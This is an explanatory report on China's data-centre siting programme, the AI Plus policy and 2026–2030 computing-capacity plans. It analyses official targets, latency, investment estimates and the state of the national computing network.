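# China's AI Plus initiative and national compute planning for 2026 to 2030

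## What were Eastern Data Western Computing and AI Plus meant to do?

Eastern Data Western Computing, launched in February 2022, is a Chinese government programme that steers data centres towards regions with cheap power and land, mostly in the west and north, so that they can do computing work for the crowded east. AI Plus is a much wider policy of spreading artificial intelligence through the economy, public services and government. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025 as Document No. 11. Both feed into the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030, whose outline the National People's Congress approved on 12 March 2026.

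### Why the west?

In 2023 about 80% of China's working data centres were close to their customers, in or around the big, rich cities where companies have their head offices, according to Huanqiu's *东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023). Land, water, electricity and upkeep all cost more there. The west has spare land, plenty of wind and solar power and, in places, a cool climate that cuts the electricity needed for cooling. An official, Sun Wei, told China Daily that Eastern Data Western Computing should work like the national schemes that carry southern water north and western electricity east. Instead of moving electricity, it sends computing work to the power source and returns the results by optical fibre.

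That journey takes time. Light covers roughly 200 kilometres of fibre in a millisecond, so a route of 2,000 kilometres costs at least 10 milliseconds each way before any router adds its share. Some work can bear this delay (latency, in the trade) and some cannot. In May 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, and three other agencies sorted the work accordingly in their plan for computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*:

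- Storage, backup, background processing and offline analysis can wait, and western data centres should take them first.
- Telemedicine, video calls, securities trading and AI inference (running a trained model to answer a request) need a one-way delay within about 20 milliseconds. Large data-centre clusters can serve them.
- High-frequency trading, connected cars and smart factories need about 10 milliseconds, and so a data centre inside the city.

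The planners did not list AI model training, but it belongs with the work that can wait because it runs for days or weeks with no user waiting. The chips do need very fast links to one another, so they must be close together. By October 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) was steering AI computing centres towards the western hubs and areas that already had a strong AI industry, through its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023).

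Inference is harder to classify. A language model usually takes far longer than 20 milliseconds to generate an answer, so a chatbot may be able to run farther from its users than the 2021 sorting implies. Models used to steer machines or for spoken conversation can tolerate less delay.

### From sites to a network

The 2021 plan named eight hubs, the regions that the state designates for national computing capacity. Four have many users: the capital region (Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei), the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area of Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao, and the paired cities of Chengdu and Chongqing, which the planners treated as a centre of demand although they are in the west. These hubs were to make room for more computing capacity in and around their cities. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have renewable power and a suitable climate,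 and were to become the country's base for computing work that can wait. The planners also warned against building faster than demand grew.

In February 2022 the same four agencies started construction at the hubs and laid out ten clusters, the zones within the hubs where large data centres should gather. The 2021 plan had allowed one cluster in each hub that covers a single province or region, and up to two in each of the others. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia therefore have one cluster each, and the hubs where the customers are have the other six. China Daily (2022) reported that even in those hubs, data centres were to move gradually out of the metropolises. Much of the programme therefore concerned moving data centres from city centres to cheaper land nearby, as well as from the coast to the interior.

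Building in the right places left a second problem, because each region had built its own centres to its own standards. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) describes the result as "computing silos". In December 2023 five authorities, including the NDRC and the new National Data Administration (NDA), issued implementation opinions usually cited as Document 1779. The 2021 plan had already included fast links between clusters and the sharing of work across regions, but only as items in a list of nine tasks. Document 1779 made a national integrated computing network the main goal. South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* described it to foreign readers the same way.

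China Daily's *每日一词|国家算力网 national computing power network* (2023) lists the document's targets for the end of 2025. The hubs were to host at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity, and green power was to supply more than 80% of the electricity used by new data centres there. The latency targets were 1 millisecond within a city, 5 within a region and 20 between hubs. A 2024 plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, repeated the 60% figure and made the siting policy stricter, calling it a "rigid constraint" under which large new data centres should go to the hub clusters first.

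Officials report that the country has largely met these targets. Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, said in August 2025 that the hubs accounted for more than 60% of new capacity (China Daily, 2025). Huanqiu's *算得快更要用得好 全国一体化算力网建设提速* (2025) reports that latencies of 20, 5 and 1 milliseconds had been achieved by the middle of that year. Wei and Jin (2026) write in *绿色算力赋能Token出海的挑战与路径* that most, though not all, new AI computing centres at the hubs use more than 80% green power.

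However, some of the targets were easy to meet. According to MIIT data that Huanqiu cited in 2023, the delay between hubs was already below 20 milliseconds at the end of 2022, a year before document 1779 made that a goal. The 60% share covers all eight hubs, including the ones around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so the country could reach it without moving any computing capacity west. In June 2026 the east still held 55.9% of China's AI computing capacity and the west 32.6%, according to 今日热点网's *2026算力网发展大会9月即将在京启幕* (2026), a notice promoting an industry conference. A share of capacity also doesn't measure how much the machines are used.

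### What an EFLOPS is

In Chinese statistics, total computing power is the sum of three kinds. General computing runs on ordinary server processors, and supercomputing serves mainly scientific work. Intelligent computing is the official term for capacity built to train and run AI models, mostly on graphics processors and other specialised chips. The unit is the EFLOPS, or 10^18 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) per second. Officials often use the PFLOPS, a thousandth of an EFLOPS, and shorten it to "P".

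Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a supernode (many AI chips in several servers, joined by fast links so that they work as one), delivers 300 PFLOPS, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). Just over three of them make one EFLOPS. The state research institute CAICT says in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that training a large foundation model takes EFLOPS-scale computing power from a cluster of about ten thousand high-end chips. CAICT considers centres of around a hundred PFLOPS enough to run models or train small ones.

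Official totals for China's computing capacity can be hard to compare. Huanqiu's *尺素金声* (2025) reports a total of 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. Six months later, the figure for intelligent computing alone was 788 EFLOPS, a ninefold rise that new construction can't explain. The likely cause is a change in numerical precision, because chips perform more operations per second when they work with shorter numbers. Recent AI totals use 16-bit numbers (FP16), while the older series probably used longer ones. MIIT's 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS, with 35% of it intelligent computing, belongs to the older series, so comparing it with the newer totals greatly overstates growth.

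The western sites now also have a use that the original plan did not name. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is in a hub that the 2021 planners meant for storage and offline work. It now has 125,000 PFLOPS, and 96% of that is intelligent computing, according to Lian (2026).

### AI Plus

The slogan is older than the document. The government's annual work report for 2025 already spoke of continuing the AI Plus initiative, as CAICT's *数据要素发展报告* (2025) notes. The State Council completed its opinions on 21 August 2025 and published them five days later, and they turned the slogan into instructions in six fields:

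- **Science and technology:** large models for research, and shared scientific datasets.
- **Industry:** AI in design, production and services, and in farming from crop breeding to drones.
- **Consumption:** AI phones, cars, home devices and robots, and applications for assistance and companionship.
- **Welfare:** teaching, assisted diagnosis, elder care, and training for people whose jobs change.
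- **Government:** city management, public services, tendering and public security.
- **Foreign cooperation:** open-source models, help for poorer countries, and a central role for the United Nations in governing AI.

Under the State Council's targets for AI Plus, the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2030 the "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society.

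These are loosely defined targets for use. The State Council did not specify whether the percentages refer to people, firms or devices, or how often someone must use an agent to count. Its list of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars and wearables, so people replacing their old phones could bring the country much of the way to 70%. A factory that reorganises its production around AI and a commuter who buys a new phone both help to meet the target, though their economic effects are very different. The goal for 2035 is not numerical.

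The State Council also set no figure for computing capacity. One clause of the opinions covers chips, large clusters and the hubs, but the number for 2030 came later, from another source. The omission is understandable in a policy about adoption, but it leaves others to work out how the two programmes connect. If agents and AI devices do reach 90% adoption, however the State Council meant to measure it, most of the extra computing will be inference, much of it for users in the east. In 2021 the planners classed inference as work that needs a quick response, and gave the west priority for work that does not. AI Plus therefore bears on the least settled question in Eastern Data Western Computing, which is how much everyday AI use can run far from the user.

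### Who plans what

Chinese planning documents form a hierarchy, and each commonly opens by citing the higher-level documents it implements. The five-year plan outline has the broadest authority because the legislature approves it and it covers the whole economy, though in general terms. State Council opinions carry the cabinet's authority on a single subject, and the AI Plus opinion is addressed to every provincial government and ministry. Ministries then write plans for their own sectors, and provinces and cities add local projects and numbers. The national digital-economy plan for 2021 to 2025, *“十四五”数字经济发展规划*, cites the five-year outline then in force as its basis. MIIT's 2025 plan for connecting computing centres, *算力互联互通行动计划*, cites document 1779. Most of these documents are instructions to officials rather than laws binding on companies, and they take effect through approvals, funding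 and access to electricity.

Three agencies matter most here. The NDRC decides where large projects should go and has a say over energy quotas, which limit how much energy a locality may use. This gives it leverage, since qualifying projects inside a hub cluster could get help obtaining a quota under the 2021 plan. The NDA, which the NDRC oversees, handles data policy and the national computing network. Its Digital China plan for 2025, summarised in Wang's *不断壮大数字领域新质生产力* (2025), included AI Plus among its main actions and set the same 300 EFLOPS target as MIIT. MIIT is responsible for industry and telecoms, including chip and server makers and the networks between data centres. It sent its 2025 plan directly to provincial communications bureaus and the state-owned telecom carriers, according to its covering notice, *工业和信息化部关于印发《算力互联互通行动计划》的通知* (2025). The remits of the NDA and MIIT overlap,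 and both run schemes to connect the country's computing centres.

Chongqing's plans show how one city applied both policies. Its 2025 draft, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, cited Eastern Data Western Computing and AI Plus, and proposed 110,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing under central scheduling by 2027, with 200 settings in which to apply AI. The final version, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), lowered the capacity to 100,000 PFLOPS and halved the number of settings. Although Chongqing is itself a hub in western China, part of the computing is to come from a base further west in Xinjiang, which has no hub. The city is backing a cluster of ten thousand chips or more there.

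## What do the new plans ask for, and what do they change?

The new plans cover computing only briefly. It gets one clause in the State Council's AI Plus opinions and, in the 15th Five-Year Plan outline, one section, a sentence in the infrastructure chapter and an entry in a box of projects. The plans keep the hubs, the national network and the preference for green power from the programme of 2022 and 2023. They also give priority to AI computing, include an interest in very large clusters, leave some room for regions outside the hubs, and encourage governments to rent computing instead of building it.

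None of these passages contains a capacity target. In September 2026, MIIT set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030. China could get more than nine-tenths of the way to that target by adding as much capacity each year as it did in the year to September 2026.

### The texts

In Clause 9 of *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and the software that runs on them, and for moving the technology for very large clusters from research into engineering. It tells officials to improve the distribution of intelligent computing across the country, refine the national integrated network, make full use of the Eastern Data Western Computing hubs, and coordinate data, computing, electricity and networks. To improve access, it also calls for better matching of supply and demand, standard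 cloud services, and computing that is cheap, green, secure and easy to use.

The outline followed about seven months later. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, gives these main instructions in Chapter 12, Section 1:

- Speed up the hub clusters, and support "regions with suitable conditions" in adding a moderate amount of capacity for work that needs a quick response.
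- Supply more high-performance intelligent computing, and study whether to build very large clusters.
- Let the market build and run computing facilities, and meet demand partly through government purchase of computing services and through leasing.
- Site computing and green electricity together, and monitor and schedule computing nationwide.
- Develop hardware and software under Chinese control, and cut the cost of computing for small and medium-sized firms.

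In Chapter 7, on infrastructure, the planners call for taking Eastern Data Western Computing further to build a "multi-level" system of facilities and a national integrated network. Box 7 lists the components: supercomputing, general and intelligent computing, public cloud services, a platform for monitoring and scheduling, and common standards for connecting and pooling machines. The box gives firm numbers for telecoms, including 500,000 base stations for 5G-Advanced (an upgraded form of 5G), but none for computing.

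Party and ministry plans have since continued to pair the computing network with power and telecoms. One example is the national informatization plan issued in October 2026 by the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body, according to Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026). The plan's only new computing item is early research into data centres in space.

### Very large clusters

Translators differ over how far the outline commits the state to very large clusters. In EUCLERA's version, officials will conduct "feasibility studies". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in a DigiChina forum, says that the outline "explores building" them. "Feasibility studies" is closer, because officials use the Chinese verb, 论证 (*lunzheng*), for the expert assessment of whether a project should go ahead. The outline uses a different verb for "explore", 探索, a few lines later when it discusses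 research into general AI.

On paper, the state has agreed to study very large clusters but has not promised to build any. A feasibility study can end in rejection or never be finished. EUCLERA uses almost the same English wording for the western route of the South-to-North Water Diversion, which engineers have debated for decades.

Companies have gone ahead with very large clusters anyway. Sugon, a Chinese server maker, completed a cluster of 100,000 domestic AI chips in July 2026, four months after the legislature approved the outline, according to 网易's *10万亿级大棋局* (2026). China Mobile said in November that it was planning several very large clusters. The outline sets no size threshold, so the studies may concern a larger cluster than Sugon's, or a site that the state would plan and pay for.

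### Room outside the hubs

The earlier programme left the most urgent work to data centres inside cities, but directed large new ones to the hubs first. The outline gives other regions more freedom to build, provided they have suitable conditions and build moderately for users who need low latency. China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026) reports that MIIT's plan turns this into three tiers, with hub facilities, regional facilities and small edge facilities close to users.

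This opening is probably small. Liu Wenqiang, of a research institute under MIIT, forecast in November that the eight hubs and three new zones for joint power and computing would hold nearly 90% of China's intelligent computing by 2030. 王 (2026), in *2026世界计算大会发布中国算力发展十大趋势*, also reports his forecast that inference would make up 85% of demand for intelligent computing. The two forecasts can both be right only if most inference can run at a hub. Half of the hubs are in regions with many users, which makes this easier.

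### Renting, and who decides

A city government that buys computing as a service has less reason to build its own data centre. The outline's support for public cloud services also discourages such building. Writing in *Forum*, Schaefer (2026), a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, links that support and the national computing network to American export controls on advanced chips. She argues that China is trying to get more work out of the hardware it already has, and cites CAICT data that put cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. Chinese state firms and agencies have tended to keep their own servers. As a result, many small data centres compete for scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a big cloud company would.

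That motive is plausible, but a wish to avoid waste would also explain these policies. Officials have worried about idle data centres since at least 2021, before the United States imposed broad chip controls in October 2022.

Schaefer also reads the outline's phrase about coordinated layout and "orderly" construction as the central government reasserting control over where capacity goes. She says local governments had rushed to build data centres without enough regard for the grid or demand. The central government already wanted to control siting, but local plans have grown larger. Hohhot approved more than 30 data centre projects in about two years, with a planned capacity of around 1,140 EFLOPS, according to 网易. That is nearly an eighth of the national target for 2030, and more than seven times what the city had running in September 2026. A rule that sends data centres to the hubs does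 not restrain Hohhot, because the city is in one.

China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026) reports that NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in building the national computing network, while the government would coordinate and guide. Companies will probably decide how much to build, while central agencies influence where they build through land, energy quotas and grid connections. If demand disappoints, China could still end up with too many data centres, even if they are all in approved locations.

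### The 9,800 EFLOPS target

MIIT published its plan for the information and communications sector on 7 September 2026. Alongside the computing target, it sets a target of 1,700 exabytes of advanced storage by 2030 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). New large data centres should keep their power usage effectiveness below 1.2, China Daily reports. This is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At 1.2, a site uses 0.2 units of electricity on cooling and other overheads for every unit that reaches the equipment.

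English reports of MIIT's plan, including *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*, list "moderate overcapacity" among its aims. This is almost certainly a mistranslation of 适度超前, the standard Chinese phrase for building somewhat ahead of demand, which EUCLERA translates as "appropriate forward planning" in the outline.

Officials now publish the national total every few months. The March figure below comes from the NDRC, via China.com.cn. The June 2026 figure is from China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026), and MIIT official Xie Cun gave the September figure at a press conference on 20 October.

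| End of month | Intelligent computing (EFLOPS) | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | about 150% |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 177% |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 146% |
| December 2030 (target) | 9,800 | |

To meet the target, capacity has to grow by a factor of 3.78 (9,800 / 2,592) between September 2026 and the end of 2030. Over those 4.25 years, that is compound growth of about 37% a year, a quarter of the latest annual rate of 146%. If growth stayed at 146%, China would reach the target in early 2028.

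That date is probably too early, because a burst of building between September 2025 and March 2026 raises the annual rate. Capacity grew by 38% from March to September 2026, or about 90% a year. At that pace, China would meet the target in late 2028.

Both calculations assume that growth compounds. If China instead adds the same amount every year, the target requires about 1,700 EFLOPS a year from here, compared with the 1,540 or so added in the year to September 2026. Without any acceleration, the total at the end of 2030 would be roughly 9,100 EFLOPS. Operators will retire some of today's machines before 2030, so actual construction would have to be somewhat higher than these figures imply. Even so, the target requires China to build at close to its present rate. Liu's forecast of about 10,000 EFLOPS, which comes from an institute under MIIT, suggests that the ministry set its target at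 roughly the level it expected China to reach.

### What the total measures

Nvidia's H100, an American AI chip from 2022 that analysts often use as a yardstick, performs just under one PFLOPS at 16-bit precision. The 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS is therefore equivalent to about 10 million H100s, and the September 2026 total to about 2.6 million. Meeting the target with Chinese hardware would take about 33,000 of Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 supernodes.

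The conversion depends on how Chinese operators report their machines' capacity. Officials usually state AI capacity at 16-bit precision, but the headline totals have no breakdown. Many chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia advertises a doubled speed for calculations that can skip certain zeros. If some operators reported these doubled figures, the true equivalent would be lower, by up to half if all of them did.

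Ten old chips can match one new chip in total operations but still be much worse at training a large model, because they have less memory and slower links between them. An EFLOPS spread over a hundred small sites also counts the same as an EFLOPS in one cluster, although only the cluster could train a leading model.

Finally, the total is a sum of maximum speeds, so an idle chip adds as much to it as a busy one. This is an odd measure of success for a plan meant to get more use out of existing machines, because a city can raise its figure by buying chips but not by finding users for them.

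### The six networks

In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, put computing into a wider infrastructure programme called the six networks. The other five are water, the new power grid, next-generation telecoms, underground urban pipelines and logistics. Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) describes this as raising computing from a supporting facility for one industry to the same rank as water and electricity.

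The programme also has an economic purpose that has little to do with AI. China is considering heavy investment in the six networks to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Officials who see data centres partly as stimulus have a reason to build them even where customers are scarce, which works against the outline's call for orderly construction.

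Most of the practical work is coordination. A data centre needs a grid connection and fibre as well as chips, and different companies supply each. Li Chao acknowledged in June that planning and pricing were still obstacles between the computing network and the grid. On 19 August, NDRC deputy head Yue Xiuhu chaired a meeting on a "2+3+N" arrangement, which would bring together the two big grid companies, the three state carriers and an open-ended number of computing companies. Yicai's *国家发改委召开“六张网”重大项目协调调度机制会* (2026) reports that all three groups spoke at the meeting.

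Yue chaired a wider meeting on 5 November, attended by officials from the finance and natural resources ministries and the central bank, among others. 每日经济新闻's *国家发展改革委召开“六张网”重大项目建设总体调度会议* (2026) lists the instructions: align the separate plans, issue supporting policies quickly, secure money and land for major projects, and draw up a work plan for 2027. 刘's *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026) reports that the NDRC said in July it was preparing a special plan or implementation scheme for each network. The November instructions suggest that some planning was still unfinished.

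### Three investment figures

The largest figure in circulation is 4 trillion yuan (about $590 billion) of new direct investment in the computing network from 2026 to 2030, which NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi announced on 31 July. The figure is an estimate, not a state budget or commitment. Jiang attributed it to unnamed "relevant institutions" and expected most of the money to come from companies, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026).

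MIIT's figure of 3.8 trillion yuan by 2030 covers all information infrastructure, including mobile and fibre networks as well as computing. Yet it is lower than the 4 trillion yuan figure for computing alone, so the two must count different things. MIIT may have left out much of what internet companies spend on their own servers, while the institutions behind the 4 trillion yuan figure may have included it.

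The third figure is 2 trillion yuan, the size of a computing blueprint that Bloomberg reported in June 2026. Trivium replied that officials had given the same sum in January 2025 and that it was small compared with American spending. The 2025 figure was a five-year estimate for data infrastructure, which includes systems for exchanging and protecting data as well as computing.

Chinese companies' reported spending supports Trivium's view of the scale. Spread over five years, 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion a year. Tencent and Alibaba together reported about 120 billion yuan of capital spending in the second quarter of 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to NetEase (网易). At that rate, the two companies would spend about 480 billion yuan a year, although some of it may go abroad or to other uses. That would be more than half of the 800 billion a year implied by the 4 trillion yuan estimate,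 without counting the state carriers or any other company.

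## How is the national computing network meant to work, and does it?

Planners want the national integrated computing network to let a customer anywhere in China rent spare computing power anywhere else in the country. By late 2026 the long-distance cables were largely in place, and officials could monitor most of the country's AI computing. Some platforms could assign their own members' jobs to another organisation's data centre, but there was no sign of a system that did this routinely for the whole country.

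### Following one job

People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) describes an animation studio in the Greater Bay Area that sends its rendering to the Gui'an cluster in Guizhou. Rendering, which turns a digital scene into finished images, suits western China because it takes a lot of computing and nobody is waiting for each frame. Suppose a similar studio has no supplier yet and looks for one on the network.

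Customers would start on one of the planned computing platforms, which Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering compares to Meituan, a food-delivery app. He says customers should be able to see which data centres are free, how good they are and what they charge. The platforms will have to recruit data centres, as Meituan had to recruit restaurants, Wu told 每日经济新闻 in *中国工程院院士邬贺铨* (2026).

Data centre owners have reasons not to offer computing capacity through a shared platform. A busy centre has none to spare, and one with idle machines may prefer to sell directly so that rivals don't see its prices. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's dispatch platform, told People's Daily that there was still no agreement on who should assign the work or how to divide the income. The Shanghai Data Bureau's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) invited the first suppliers to apply to the city's platform,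 and required them to report their capacity and be legally established in Shanghai. The requirement to be established there makes it harder for a data centre in Guizhou to sell through the platform.

Next, the platform has to find suitable chips. Software tuned for one company's chips often needs rewriting before it runs well on another's, so a data centre with spare capacity may still be useless to the studio. Training one model on a mixture of chips is harder still, because the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones.

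When the studio then sends its files, the volume of data is usually a bigger problem than the delay. Sending 100 terabytes takes more than nine days at 1 gigabit per second and about 22 hours at 10. China has built more than 70 high-capacity channels around the hubs in two years, and network performance between the hubs has improved by 10%, according to Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). The 10% could refer to speed, delay or reliability. China Telecom is also laying a trunk cable between Xi'an and Chongqing with 16 times the capacity of the previous generation. A small studio still needs a fast connection from its office to the trunk network.

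Once the job is running, latency matters only if someone is waiting for the answer. The studio would not notice a delay of tens of milliseconds, but someone talking to a voice assistant might. People's Daily reports that by the end of 2025 the delay from every province to the hubs was below 20 milliseconds. Yet Xia Zhongmou of Taichu, a chip company, told 每日经济新闻 that users in Beijing or Shenzhen could face more than 50 milliseconds when they used computing centres in the west. The two figures may measure different things. Urumqi, which is not in a hub, is about 3,400 kilometres from Shenzhen, so even a straight fibre would need 34 milliseconds for the round trip.

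MIIT is also working on shorter connections and wants at least 75% of metropolitan areas to have access to computing within 1 millisecond by 2028, according to Yicai Global (2026). Only data centres in or near a city can meet that standard.

Finally, the studio has to pay for the computing time. An hour on one chip can be worth several hours on another, so buyers need a common way to compare offers. Without one, the studio could choose the lowest hourly rate and still pay the most in total for its film.

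### The interconnection action plan

MIIT's 2025 plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, addresses most of these obstacles. Each pool of computing would get a standard code showing its owner, industry, location, type and specification. Platforms would use common interfaces to check whether machines were free and send them work. MIIT also wants software libraries that support several kinds of chip, and rules for measuring, pricing and trading computing.

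MIIT's plan calls for fairly complete standards, codes and rules by 2026. By then, the leading companies' "public" computing should also be connected, with work moving between owners, chip types and regions. By 2028, nearly all public computing in China should be connected in a standard way, so that users can find and obtain it on demand. "Public" probably means capacity that an owner offers to outside customers. If so, an internet company that keeps its chips for its own models could stay out, and China could meet the 2028 goal with much of its best hardware missing from the network.

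Some of the work due in 2026 appears to be late. At an industry conference in September, China Telecom's general manager, Liu Guiqing, called on the industry to build a common system for identifying, measuring and trading computing. MIIT's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, urged faster drafting of a guide to computing standards, Science and Technology Daily reports. Under the plan, both the system and the guide were meant to be largely ready by the end of the year.

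### Monitoring is not dispatch

The NDA and MIIT each have a monitoring system. Xinhua reported in July that the NDA's platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, about 72% of the national total in March 2026. In September, People's Daily put the share at just over 60%. Growth in computing outside the platform could explain the drop, since 1,370 EFLOPS would be 63% of the June total. More than 20 organisations that dispatch computing had joined the platform, which was still officially for testing and verification.

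MIIT announced in September that its China Computing Platform had achieved integrated monitoring nationwide. A year earlier, the platform had been connected to those of only ten provinces. "Nationwide" probably means that every province takes part, not that MIIT can monitor every machine.

A data centre's owner only has to send in data for the centre to be monitored. To take on outside work, the owner also has to accept the customer, provide the right software, agree a price and take responsibility if the job fails. Gao Wen, who heads the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, compares the network to a power grid through which plants sell surplus electricity. The comparison is useful but overstates how easily computing capacity can be shared. Electricity from different power stations is interchangeable once it reaches the grid, but two data centres with the same number of free EFLOPS may not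 be able to run the same program.

In July, Gao described three stages of building the network and said the first, pooling resources, was 70% complete, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). A DoNews brief, *高文院士详解中国算力网三阶段发展路径* (2026), adds that he expected intelligent dispatch to take about five more years and effortless use more than ten years. An AI model wrote that brief, so these estimates need confirmation. If they are right, intelligent dispatch will arrive around 2031, after the current five-year plan has ended.

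The best evidence that dispatch can work comes from the national supercomputing internet, a separate network for research and AI. It links more than 30 centres with about 200,000 AI cards. State television reported in May 2026, in an item carried by Huanqiu, that managing the centres together had raised their use from under 50% to full capacity. Research jobs suit dispatch well because many can wait until a machine is free. Rising demand for AI might have filled some of the machines anyway.

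A national service platform has also attracted more than 10,000 business users, over 200 suppliers and some 2,000 computing products, China Daily reported in September. These numbers are respectable for a marketplace, but a business can register without buying much. The volume of computing work that moves from one owner to another would be a better measure of whether the network works.

Engineers are also trying to split single jobs between sites. Wu says data centres around Beijing can each process part of the data, or handle successive stages of the same calculation. The sites have to keep exchanging results, so this works best over short distances. Splitting jobs could therefore help several mid-sized centres near Beijing more than it would help a centre in Xinjiang.

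### Eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones

Officials now describe the network's geography as "8+10+3". The eight hubs and ten clusters date from 2021 and 2022. The three are new computing-electricity coordination zones, where data centres and power supply are to develop together. Xinjiang is probably one of them. It is a pilot province for this kind of coordination and gets the same policy treatment as the hubs, according to Xinjiang Daily's *算力起势* (2026).

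MIIT has also approved 17 regional nodes to connect computing centres under its interconnection scheme. These are not additional hubs. One opened in September in Langfang, a city between Beijing and Tianjin that has about 200 EFLOPS of computing power, nearly a tenth of the national total.

### Matching computing with power

China's data centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.6% of national consumption. Xinhua reports that analysts at China Galaxy Securities expect them to use more than 700 billion by 2030. At that scale, data centres would be a problem for the grid, but they could also buy wind and solar power that western provinces struggle to export.

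The case for building data centers is easiest to make in Inner Mongolia. Green electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, data centers can use natural cooling for nearly ten months a year, and the network delay to Beijing is no more than 5 milliseconds, according to China Daily. That delay is short enough for the region to run chatbots for users in the capital, as well as the storage and offline work that planners assigned it in 2021. Xinjiang has offered electricity for as little as 0.31 yuan but is much farther from the big eastern cities.

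Electricity is a small part of the price of computing. An AI chip that draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, uses 0.35 yuan of electricity an hour in Inner Mongolia. Renting an advanced chip normally costs many times that. A customer could therefore lose the whole saving on electricity if the chips in western China were slightly slower or the software needed much adapting.

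Near Hohhot, the state power company Huadian has built 360 megawatts of wind and solar capacity with dedicated lines to data centres. This capacity supplied 43% of the data centres' electricity in the first phase, and Huadian planned to raise that to more than 86% by the end of 2026. In Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, a project that opened in July 2025 combines wind, solar, batteries and a data centre. The data centre uses the local wind and solar power first, then the batteries, and draws on the main grid only when both fall short.

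Operators can also move work to hours when power is plentiful. In a Guizhou trial that began in May 2026, customers can choose to run jobs when wind and solar output is high and demand is low. The system has also moved jobs between regions, and some users' computing costs have fallen by more than 10%, Xinhua reports. Experts it interviewed said such coordination was still at an early stage. China has not yet settled what a flexible data centre is worth to the grid, or how operators, power companies and customers should share the gains.

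The cost of chips limits how much computing can be scheduled around the weather. A data centre that ran only half the time, waiting for wind, would need twice as many chips to do the same work. Inference also has to run when people ask for it. If it reaches 85% of demand for intelligent computing by 2030, as Liu Wenqiang forecasts, a smaller share of the work can wait for good weather.

### Chongqing and Xinjiang

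Chongqing is a test of the network over a longer distance. The city government could dispatch 30,000 PFLOPS of computing power in 2025 and aims to reach 50,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027. It plans two separate fibre routes to Xinjiang, so that one broken cable does not cut the connection. It also wants the number of local firms using computing to rise from 2,000 to 10,000.

A data centre in Yiwu, a small desert county in eastern Xinjiang, has already supplied 2,000 PFLOPS to the Chongqing carmaker Changan for training self-driving models, its operator told Xinhua. This arrangement avoids most of the obstacles that the animation studio would face, because training can tolerate the delay and one large customer can justify a dedicated line and the work of adapting its software. It shows that western data centres can serve a distant company, but does not establish that buyers and sellers with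 no existing relationship can easily trade computing through a national platform.

Xinjiang Daily acknowledges that data centres there need large investments and take a long time to pay back. The region also needs better long-distance networks and more skilled staff.

### How much has moved west?

At the end of June 2026, the east had 55.9% of China's intelligent computing capacity (about 1,220 EFLOPS), the west 32.6% (about 710 EFLOPS), the centre 10.6% and the northeast 0.9%. Xie Cun of MIIT gave these shares at a State Council press conference on 20 July, IT之家 reports.

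Liu forecasts that the hubs and zones will hold nearly 90% by 2030. Some hubs are in the east, so this could happen without a large move west, and the eastern share could stay at 55.9%. The eastern city of Langfang alone has more intelligent computing than Hohhot in the west.

The location of the chips is an imperfect measure because a western data centre may serve mainly western customers. The amount of computing work from the east that runs in the west would be a more direct test of the programme.

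### Full racks and idle chips

At the same press conference, Xie said that 71.4% of the country's data-centre rack capacity was occupied. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) translates this as "rack utilization", but the Chinese term, 上架率, refers to how much of the rack space has equipment installed, not how much work the equipment does.

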